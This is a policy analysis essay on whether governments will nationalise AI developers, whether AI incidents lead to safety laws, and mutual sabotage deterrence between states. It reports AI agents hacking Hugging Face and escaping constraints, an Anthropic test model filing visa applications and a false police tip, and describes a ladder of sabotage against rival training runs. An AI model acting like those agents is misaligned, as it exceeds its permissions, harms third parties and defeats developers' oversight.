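Chip controls limit what an AI developer can build, but the developer's owners still decide how to use the chips it has. In a government takeover, officials would make those decisions. No government had openly taken over a frontier developer by early December 2026, but the US government had bought stakes in dozens of other companies and had discussed doing the same with AI companies.

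The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the real contest is over who holds a model's weights, who may use the model and who decides on its release. A government can gain power over all three without buying shares in the company, so ownership may be the wrong thing to watch.

### From contracts to a state project

A contract is the loosest tie between a government and an AI company. Staff who work on classified systems need security clearances, and the government sets the rules for the networks where the models run. According to the Cairo Review, Anthropic has gone further and placed engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China, even though the Department of War calls the company a supply-chain risk.

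Reporting and testing rules give officials an early look at new models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their safety tests and their largest computing clusters. Trump revoked it in January 2025, and his own early-access scheme is voluntary. The White House Accord, under which six companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of 2026, is also voluntary, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

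The government can also buy shares. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* attributes the count to the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, whose analyst says the administration acted without approval from Congress. Owning shares doesn't always give the government control. It agreed to provide up to $8.9 billion for about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but it has no board seat and promised to vote with the directors on most matters. At US Steel, by contrast, a "golden share" lets it veto some corporate decisions.

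Trump has also influenced Nvidia without owning a stake in it. In late November he joined a board meeting by phone to argue for Jensen Huang's return as chief executive, according to a Semafor report cited by Mollman in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*. The board reinstated Huang hours later and said that input from senior officials had satisfied it on national security.

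Government orders take decisions away from a company one at a time, as the June letter about Fable did. In a government-run project, officials would choose the goals, direct the researchers and hold the model weights.

| Arrangement | United States, December 2026 | China, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and clearances | Several frontier developers supply the military and intelligence agencies | State bodies buy AI services and rent computing power |
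| Reporting and testing | Voluntary early access for officials | Compulsory registration and security assessments for public services |
| Shareholdings | Intel and dozens of others, but no announced stake in a frontier developer | State funds hold shares in some developers |
| Compulsory orders | One known case, against Anthropic in June | Administrative instructions, often unpublished |
| Government-run frontier project | None publicly known | None publicly known |

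Government stakes in the AI developers themselves came close to becoming official policy in the summer of 2026. Dolan recounts in *Automatic for the people?* that officials held preliminary talks with OpenAI's Sam Altman and others about companies voluntarily giving the government shares. Trump liked the idea of "a partnership with the American public". By July, Altman was suggesting that each leading developer give the government a 5% stake, according to a Financial Times report cited by Moon in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). No deal has become public since.

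At Anthropic's November valuation of nearly $2 trillion, 5% of Anthropic alone would be worth about $100 billion, roughly ten times what the government has committed to all its stakes so far. Some critics reasonably worry that a government with so much money in AI would regulate it gently, but the government has long had a larger financial interest in these companies than a 5% share would add, because federal corporate tax takes 21% of profits. Voting rights and vetoes would change the government's role more than the added financial interest would.

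### How Beijing controls its developers

The Cairo Review calls the Chinese approach "state steering". Officials can influence a private developer through model registration, data rules, government purchases, partnerships with state-owned companies, access to computing power and small shareholdings. In 2021, for example, a state-backed fund took a 1% stake in the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops AI models, and gained the right to appoint a director.

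Because the Chinese government has these tools, it gains less from seizing a company outright and could lose a lot. The country's best developers depend on open research, paying customers, and young engineers who can move elsewhere. If a state-run laboratory lost its best researchers or had to wait for approval at every step, extra computing power might not make up for it.

The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in military work, whereas American agencies openly use models from several US developers. Public evidence about Chinese military programmes is thin, so this is weak evidence that the laboratories aren't deeply involved. But it still counts against the common American assumption that Beijing has already effectively nationalised its developers.

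Several events could change Beijing's approach, including a war over Taiwan, a serious AI accident, a developer that resisted official guidance or an American breakthrough that China could not match. Even then, the Cairo Review expects officials to begin with tighter licensing, more party staff inside companies and compulsory access to models, measures that could leave a company's owners and name unchanged.

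### How the forecasts have fared

The best-known forecast comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project". He imagined the leading laboratories agreeing, more or less voluntarily, to join a national effort, with the core researchers moving to a secure site.

He correctly predicted that the security agencies would become closely involved with frontier developers, and roughly when Washington would become alarmed. But developers still compete, and no merger or secure national site has appeared. The administration has also responded to the alarm differently than he predicted. When Altman, Dario Amodei and others called for slower development in September 2026, Trump dismissed the demand for stronger guardrails, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers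 to ensure their tech is safe*. A government project by his deadline, the end of 2028, is still possible, but it would need a sharp change of course.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The details were milder than the name suggests, as the commission proposed long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress has not followed the recommendation. In November 2025, Trump also compared his Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but that programme has the Energy Department link its supercomputers and scientific data for AI-assisted research rather than build AGI.

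*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, had China begin to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026 and gather its best developers around one huge site. This was among the first major state actions in the story. Mid-2026 has passed and nothing of the kind has become public, although *AI 2027* offered one plausible path and didn't claim that every event in it was likely. In the American half of the story, China steals a model in early 2027, and the president considers nationalising the leading company but leaves it in private hands under tighter security. In one of the two endings, he later uses the Defense Production Act to close its American competitors' AGI projects and move most of their compute to the leader. Those dates are still ahead.

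Forecasts of soft nationalisation have been the most accurate. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis argued in August 2024 that Washington would gradually gain control through many separate policies, and that a full takeover was unlikely. Two years later, the Cairo Review judged that soft nationalisation was "already underway". In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) sees the same process in several countries, including India, where the government may take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for public support.

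That success comes partly from how broad the idea is. If subsidies, contracts and export rules all count as nationalisation, almost any policy confirms the forecast. A more informative test is whether government control accumulates, and so far it has both grown and receded. Trump cancelled Biden's compulsory reporting, and the Commerce Department withdrew the Fable order after 18 days. The Cairo Review expects disputes like the one over Fable to produce lasting new powers, but Congress had not passed any by early December.

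### What law and precedent allow

In the Manhattan Project, the US government hired private organisations to do much of the work, whereas people who want a similar project for AI often picture the state taking over an industry. No atomic bomb industry existed when the US Army took charge of the effort to build one in 1942. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the University of California operated the Los Alamos laboratory. The government owned the sites and chose the goal, while contractors supplied the managers and much of the expertise.

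AI companies are in a stronger position than DuPont was, because they already own the technology the government would want. A president could offer them contracts like DuPont's. If a company refused, the president would face the question the Supreme Court decided in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, which was whether a president can seize private companies without authorization from Congress.

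In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' managers kept running the mills on the government's behalf. The mill owners sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. The majority held that his power to issue the order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself", and found it in neither. Five years earlier, Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents this kind of power to deal with strikes.

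Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has shaped later cases more than the majority opinion has. He thought a president's authority was strongest when Congress had approved the action, weakest when Congress had opposed it, and uncertain when Congress was silent. Congress has passed no law on seizing AI developers. The Cairo Review notes that a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. This is a sign of interest, but a draft bill gives the president no authority.

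Older US laws would only partly help the government take over an AI company. The Defense Production Act once included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The act still lets a president put government orders first, direct scarce supplies and pay for new production. A separate 1948 law lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for military goods. Government lawyers might try to apply it to a data centre, but they would have to persuade a judge that an AI model is the kind of article Congress meant.

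Even if a valid law authorized a takeover, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay just compensation. Buying Anthropic at its November valuation would cost about a quarter of what the federal government spends in a year. A president therefore has good reason to prefer a deal. Intel agreed to give the government a 10% stake days after Trump called for its chief executive to resign. The pressure produced a shareholding without a seizure that anyone could challenge.

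The steel case also protects AI companies less than it protected the mills. The Supreme Court ended Truman's seizure after eight weeks, and the owners got working mills back. If officials held an AI developer for eight weeks, they could copy its model weights on the first day. A judge could order them to delete the copies, but the company would struggle to confirm that they had.

### The public argument in 2026

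In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of each of the largest AI companies. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) explains that the companies would pay a one-time 50% tax in stock to a public fund, which would hold the shares, take seats on the boards and pay dividends to citizens. Unlike Altman's 5%, this stake would give the public a large say in how the companies behave.

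David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI czar in May but still advised the president, called the plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation, according to Ma in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026). In September he told CBS News that developers were responsible for making their own products safe, and that those who couldn't should "step aside for people who can". He also accused developers of frightening the public. Sacks is a venture capitalist with technology investments, but the Cairo Review, which is much more sympathetic to oversight, makes the related point that developers strengthen the case for state control when they compare their products to nuclear weapons.

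Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the military, warned in March that nationalisation would follow if Silicon Valley took people's office jobs and also refused to help the armed forces. In response to the general worry about nationalisation, Altman said that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought it unlikely on the current path. Both remarks appear in Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

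Adam Thierer makes the free-market case in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He rejects both outright government ownership and equity stakes because he thinks both rest on the belief that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He argues that competing companies discover which ideas work, whereas officials who own part of an industry have to pick which firms and methods to support. He would address the risks through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

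That is a strong argument against officials choosing products, but it is weaker against a small, non-voting government stake, which leaves those decisions with the company. Competition also does little to protect outsiders if a company's mistake could cause a catastrophe, so their protection depends largely on whether Congress passes the general rules Thierer prefers to government ownership.

On the left, the journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to confiscate AI companies without payment. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few men whom the public cannot supervise, and names the Defense Production Act as the "lever". The Act in its present form probably doesn't allow this, and the Constitution requires compensation. Ackerman also objects to the industry embedding itself in the "Security State", but a president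 who used a defence law to take the companies would probably put that same security state in charge of them.

The technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders suggest a gentler route in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). The government would take over the companies if investors abandoned them, and could then align their models with democratic values instead of profit. After Anthropic's successful share sale in November, investors seem unlikely to abandon it soon.

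A government that took over a developer might gain less than it expected, because researchers can resign and many could find other work at home or abroad. The Army could recruit physicists in 1942 because most of them wanted to defeat Germany, but many AI researchers would object to working for the Department of War. The risk of losing researchers may restrain a president more than the courts do.

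If AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI, a government taking over a company would need only the weights, the data centres and a small number of willing staff. Anthropic wrote in June that models were getting closer to improving themselves without human intervention. Automated research could therefore remove the main practical obstacle to a takeover, the need for researchers' cooperation, just when a government would most want to take over. It would also end the researchers' power to slow a reckless project by walking out.

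### Would one project be safer than several?

One safety argument for a state project is that it would remove competition between domestic companies. A company that pauses alone can lose its customers to a domestic competitor. A single national project would not face that risk, so it could stop to study a dangerous model, though foreign competition would still limit the length of the pause.

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, merging companies into a national project could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, but a rise in enmity could cancel the benefit. Suppose five teams have a maximum capability of µ = 1, none knows how capable any team is, and enmity between them is moderate, at e = 0.4. Each takes precautions of 1/(0.4 × 5) = 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. If four of them merge into a national project facing one foreign rival, and enmity stays the same, both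 sides take every precaution and the risk falls to zero. But if the merger turns a commercial contest into a national one and enmity rises to 1, precautions fall back to 1/(1 × 2) = 0.5, and the risk is the same as before the merger.

An openly national AI project would probably increase hostility between rival countries. The Cairo Review warns that each country already sees the other's closer ties with AI developers as preparation for war. A national project would confirm those fears and give a rival one obvious target for sabotage.

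Better security is the other main attraction of a takeover. AI companies are far from secure enough to stop a powerful state from stealing their model weights, and a government could supply guarded sites, vetted staff and counterintelligence. The Manhattan Project had all of these, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought point out in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that a single project has fewer places to defend but gives foreign spies a stronger motive to get in. The government could also require private companies to adopt much of the same protection without owning them.

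Secrecy would make mistakes harder to find. Amazon's researchers could report a weakness in Fable because they had access to it, and Anthropic could publicly dispute the finding. In a classified project, outside researchers would have nothing to test and staff could go to prison for publishing their doubts. Few people could check the atomic bomb project. Even Truman knew little about it as vice president, and he learned the full story only after he became president, less than four months before he used the bomb.

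The Manhattan Project also continued after the original reason for it was gone. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined because he feared a German bomb, and he left in late 1944 when it became clear that Germany wasn't close to building one. Most of his colleagues stayed. A national AI project could similarly outlast the foreign competition that justified it, since by then it would have military customers, a budget and thousands of employees.

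Much of a takeover's effect would depend on who was in charge, so arguments about one have to consider the officials actually in office. In September 2026, the heads of the two leading American developers were asking for a slower pace, while Trump rejected stronger guardrails and Sacks argued that China would race ahead during a pause. A takeover that month would have transferred control over the pace from people who at least said they wanted to slow down to people who didn't. The companies' statements may mean little, though, and another administration might be more cautious.

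Concentrated power would be the hardest problem to repair after a government takeover. If a president, who already commands the armed forces, also controlled the country's only frontier AI project, no independent developer could refuse an unlawful request, and Congress, the courts and the press would have no competing model to use. Amodei told CBS in September that a government acting alone could misuse AI as easily as any company. He prefers joint oversight by several democracies, according to remarks quoted in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. He has an obvious interest in keeping his company out of government control, but the argument doesn't depend on his motives. Hadshar and Davidson also tentatively oppose a single project, mainly because it would concentrate power.

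On balance, a state project looks more dangerous than several private developers under strong common rules. The United States doesn't have such rules yet, so the comparison could change. If companies were cutting their precautions to beat each other and Congress would not act, a single state project with real checks might be better.

The history of nuclear energy suggests what those checks would need to include. In 1946, Congress took the atomic programme from the Army and gave it to a civilian commission, with a permanent congressional committee to oversee it. That was an improvement, but the commission had to promote nuclear power as well as make it safe, and critics came to think that it favoured promotion. In 1974, Congress abolished the commission and made a separate regulator responsible for safety. An AI project would need a separate safety regulator from the start, with inspectors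 who had full access to the models, reported to Congress as well as the president, and could stop a training run.

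## Do serious AI incidents lead governments to impose safety rules?

Congress would have to pass a law to give a regulator the power to stop a training run, and it has often passed safety laws only after a disaster. In autumn 1937, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans because its maker had dissolved the drug in a poisonous solvent. A bill to strengthen the drug laws had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In June 1938, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it.

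Many AI safety researchers and campaigners expect AI to follow a similar path. They call a frightening but limited accident a "warning shot". They hope that the public would find out about such an accident and that politicians would then overcome the opposition to binding rules before anything worse happens. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed warning shots in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) as one way society might notice its mistakes in time, but he cautioned against relying on them. Some campaigners are more confident. Phil Aroneanu, who runs Irreplaceable, a group that wants to halt frontier development, expects political resistance to regulation to "break dramatically", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

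### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. The attack began during an internal test of how well models could exploit security flaws and involved an unreleased OpenAI model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

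AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that it was the first in a series of incidents in which OpenAI's systems escaped their constraints. An intrusion into an Australian government health portal led to an inquiry there, though an inquiry can only recommend rules.

On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said the model had not hacked its systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Police in Philadelphia said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder.

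These incidents nearly met the theory's conditions. AI systems had acted without permission against real targets, the public found out, and the damage was limited.

### Congress wrote bills quickly

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described the bill as a response to an "unprecedented" incident. The bill would require the largest developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order could be liable for $20 million a day.

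But the bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill applies to systems a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test and used an unreleased model. A court might decide that the agents were no longer in a test once they attacked a real company, but OpenAI had still not offered the model to anyone.

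A second bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would regulate companies' internal operations more closely. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would require independent audits and incident reports, and let the commerce secretary suspend the development, deployment or "internal use" of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. That would give the government the kind of emergency power it lacked in June, when it had to use export law to restrict Fable.

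The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released in June, so the July attack did not prompt it. But the attack added to the bill's agenda. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam called for new language on containment (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Containment means keeping an AI system inside the environment its developer has set for it.

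The sponsors have since disagreed about state laws. As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, including audits and incident reporting. Trahan now wants to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Obernolte has not accepted her changes, and she may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

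Other members of Congress want to make companies liable when their agents hack someone, or to ban superintelligence. On 4 December, AP found no clear consensus about which ideas would make it into a final law. By then, Congress had passed neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor the FRONTIER Act.

### The White House chose promises

President Trump opposed new rules throughout. In mid-September, after leading developers had called for a slower pace, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported. On 29 September, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

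The Accord is one page long. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* sets out its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

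The promise about hacking addresses what happened at Hugging Face. It applies during training as well as after release, so it covers more of a developer's internal work than the AI Kill Switch Act would.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. A company can therefore choose an undemanding auditor and still comply. Amazon and Microsoft, which both develop AI models, are not among the six signatories.

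The Accord could still acquire some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could in principle act against a company that falsely told customers it was following the Accord. The Accord also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A future Congress that wanted to do so could start from a list of measures that six companies have already called critical to safety.

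On 3 December, administration officials and the companies set deadlines for the promises. CNA reports that by 31 December each company should have its internal team and outside auditor, and should announce how it will monitor its models for unexpected access to other systems. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to hold their first board reviews by then. None of these deadlines had passed by early December, so it was too early to tell whether the Accord had changed how developers work.

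The administration has been less open about its plans for reviewing models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it met the main developers on 4 August to end confusion over the regulation of frontier models, but kept the resulting rulebook private. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish its framework, partly so that members of Congress could use it in writing their own rules. The framework may help officials review models, but because it is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether the incidents made it stricter.

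### A duty to report without a penalty

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy on AI. Five days later, after Anthropic's disclosure, the force's leaders announced that AI companies must report incidents immediately and repair the damage, a process they described as "not optional".

Curi and colleagues observed that the statement named no penalty and no means of enforcement. It also cited no law creating the duty, so a company that kept quiet might not be breaking the law. The demand could still have an effect, because developers have reason to fear losing government contracts or receiving a letter like the one Anthropic got in June.

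The Force then began slower work. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until mid-February, to settle how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. According to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the Force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting. Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Department of War, took on the job of building a system for developers to warn the government about breaches and jailbreaks.

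Such a system could fix a weakness in the warning-shot theory, which is that governments can respond only to incidents they know about. Anthropic's model submitted its first visa application in May, but the company discovered the incidents only in late September and told the State Department in October. If the company hadn't looked, or hadn't told anyone, the incidents could not have influenced policy.

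The FTC has gone further legally, because it can compel companies to answer. It is investigating several leading AI developers for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and the law firm Baker Botts expects it to demand documents and testimony from executives. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack probably didn't cause it, though it may have made it more urgent. Baker Botts nevertheless presents the investigation as part of the reaction to the summer's breaches. An investigation can also end without a new rule.

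### Most binding rules came first

Most of the binding rules on frontier developers come from laws passed before July. A California law signed in September 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York followed in December 2025 with a law that gives developers 72 hours to report and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

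As signed, the California law has a gap much like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act. It counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and only if the deception indicates a greater risk of catastrophe. A developer could therefore argue that it did not have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

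The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce this requirement. It can demand information from a developer, evaluate a model and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The EU had set the date for these powers two years earlier, so they were not a response to the attack on Hugging Face, which happened three weeks before they took effect.

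The table separates measures that followed the incidents from those already under way.

| Measure | Link to the incidents | Legal force | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Direct response to Hugging Face | Binding if passed | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Earlier draft; the attack added demands | Binding if passed | Trahan is rewriting it |
| White House Accord | Followed the incidents and developers' calls to slow down | Voluntary | First deadline 31 December |
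| Federal demand for incident reports | Direct response to Anthropic's disclosure | Officials call it compulsory but state no penalty | Reporting system planned |
| FTC investigation | Reportedly began before OpenAI's disclosure | Can compel evidence | Under way |
| California law | None, signed in 2025 | Binding | In force |
| New York law | None, signed in 2025 | Binding | In force from 1 January |
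| EU enforcement powers | None, set in 2024 | Binding | Available since August |

The June order that restricted Fable, the most forceful American action of the year against a model, also came before the July attack on Hugging Face and responded to what a model might do. No comparable public order followed when agents actually attacked a company. This counts against the view that the severity of an incident determines the strength of the response.

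### Why the responses differed

The reason the administration gives most openly is still fear of losing to China, which was Trump's stated objection to the executive order in May. He also argues that existing law can deal with people who misuse AI. Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to AFP. On this view, an accident at an American company is a reason to fix that company's security, but a general slowdown would be more dangerous. An accident therefore changes the administration's conclusion only if it makes going fast look riskier than coming second.

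The industry's influence is harder to judge. David Sacks and Nvidia's Jensen Huang both advise the president, and the Accord leaves the companies in charge of their own safety. But some of the same companies had asked for a slower pace, and many AI leaders said governments should help supervise development. Their appeals may have backfired. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC and helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to obtain rules that keep out competitors. If officials see every request for regulation as a commercial tactic, developers' warnings will do little to bring about binding rules.

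The government's response also seems to depend on who was harmed. The attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of agents hurt a private company and led the White House to a voluntary agreement. The 20 visa applications did almost no damage, but they involved a government department, and officials declared reporting compulsory the day after hearing of them. There may be other explanations, since incidents had been accumulating for months and the new Force had a reason to show its authority. Neither case resembles the 1937 drug disaster, in which parents could describe to Congress how their children had died.

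Public opinion favours more caution, though it isn't clear how much the incidents contributed. In a September poll by AP and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Crowell & Moring report that in an exit poll at the November elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Neither result measures concern about AI alone, because people also oppose data centres for their use of electricity and water.

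The incidents may still lead to a safety law because Democrats won both chambers in the elections and take control in January. Lau and colleagues put the Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. If Trump vetoed a safety bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. In the Senate, with every member voting, that would take all 56 Democrats and 11 Republicans. A safety bill will therefore probably become law before 2029 only if Trump accepts it or many Republicans vote to override his veto.

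Congress has its own obstacles. Some incoming committee chairs have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their committees. More than two dozen House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of future incidents quickly and advise Congress on how to respond. The caucus could help after the next incident, since few members of Congress can judge a company's account of its own failure.

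It is too early to say that the warning shots of 2026 failed. The 1938 drug law came about eight months after the deaths that prompted it, and the attack on Hugging Face was less than five months old in early December. But Franklin Roosevelt's administration had proposed the drug bill before the deaths, and the deaths removed opposition to it in Congress. AI bills lack that presidential support, because the president in 2026 is the main opponent of binding rules and signed the Accord instead.

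That earlier bill also suggests that safety advocates can prepare legislation before the next incident, since Congress had a detailed proposal ready when the deaths occurred. In July 2026, Lieu and Moran took only two days to produce a bill, but it excluded incidents in structured testing. Advocates who expect another warning shot could decide now how a law should define an incident, and make sure the definition covers unreleased models and tests that go wrong.

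## Would rival states sabotage or attack an AI project?

A government can't set safety laws for a foreign AI project, but it might try to damage the project if it believes its survival is at stake. Supporters of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) expect the threat of sabotage to deter bids for AI dominance. By early December 2026, nobody had publicly shown that a state had sabotaged a rival's frontier training project. The debate therefore rests mostly on theory, along with one case of drone strikes on data centres during a regional war.

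### The threat and the ladder

The idea comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang released in early 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state that built a superintelligence could dominate every other state if it kept control of it, and would endanger them all if it lost control. Rivals have a reason to stop the project in either case. The argument appeals to some people who worry about AI safety, because a government that has never taken loss of control seriously might still act out of fear of its rival.

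Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a ladder of responses:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building and how far it has got.
2. Hackers or bribed insiders quietly degrade a training run, so that the finished model performs badly.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or the power plants that supply it.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centres.

*Superintelligence Strategy* says the lower rungs of the escalation ladder would usually be enough. It compares the result to mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear superpower attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state would not bid for dominance because it would expect to lose the project.

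Such a threat could easily start a war by mistake, so the paper also sets conditions for keeping it stable. It says states should tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular steps. They should build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They should also let rivals see enough of what happens inside to distinguish ordinary commercial AI from a bid for superintelligence.

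The same reasoning leads Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang to oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI. Rivals could easily find its data centres and would understand its purpose. Many researchers at American developers have family in rival countries, and many others would fail to get a security clearance. Protecting the project from a superpower's spies would take so much time and money that the United States could lose the lead the project was meant to secure. Most of these objections also apply to a very large private project, since a government that fears the result will not care much who owns the project. The main difference is that with an official project, the United States would be stating its intent publicly.

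Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that the paper's critics often conflate its two claims. The paper predicts that states will behave this way, and it also recommends a world of mutual threats as the safest realistic path to superintelligence. Someone could accept the prediction but still fear the outcome.

### A one in four chance?

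Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), breaks the prediction into three premises, with the United States as the leader and China as the state that fears it:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. Either the Communist Party would fall or China would stop being a great power.
2. China therefore attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months.
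3. The United States backs down instead of risking a third world war.

He gives these premises probabilities of about 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming the earlier premises are true. Multiplying them gives roughly 25%. The table shows how that result changes if only one of the figures changes.

| Premise | Delaney's figure | Result at 30% | Result at 90% | Result if certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose its power | 70% | 11% | 32% | 36% |
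| China attacks | 60% | 13% | 38% | 42% |
| The United States backs down | 60% | 13% | 38% | 42% |

Being certain of any one premise would still leave the result below 50%, so a reader who thinks MAIM is more likely than not has to be more confident than Delaney about at least two premises.

His figures also imply about a 17% chance that China attacks and causes a long delay but the United States does not back down. The chance of an attack that causes a long delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, and the United States does not back down in four out of ten of those cases. This outcome is more worrying than the 25% because it is the most likely to end in a major war.

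The 25% leaves out the outcome that supporters of MAIM most want, in which the threat alone persuades the United States not to race. China would then never need to attack, so the second premise, as Delaney defines it, would be false. He does say that the United States might choose not to race visibly if it expected to give in later, but he doesn't include that case in his multiplication. The 25% is therefore closer to an estimate of the chance that sabotage works than of the chance that deterrence works.

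Delaney calls the premises "largely independent", but he also says that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate, so the last two premises affect each other. Multiplying the probabilities is still valid as long as each one is conditional on the earlier premises.

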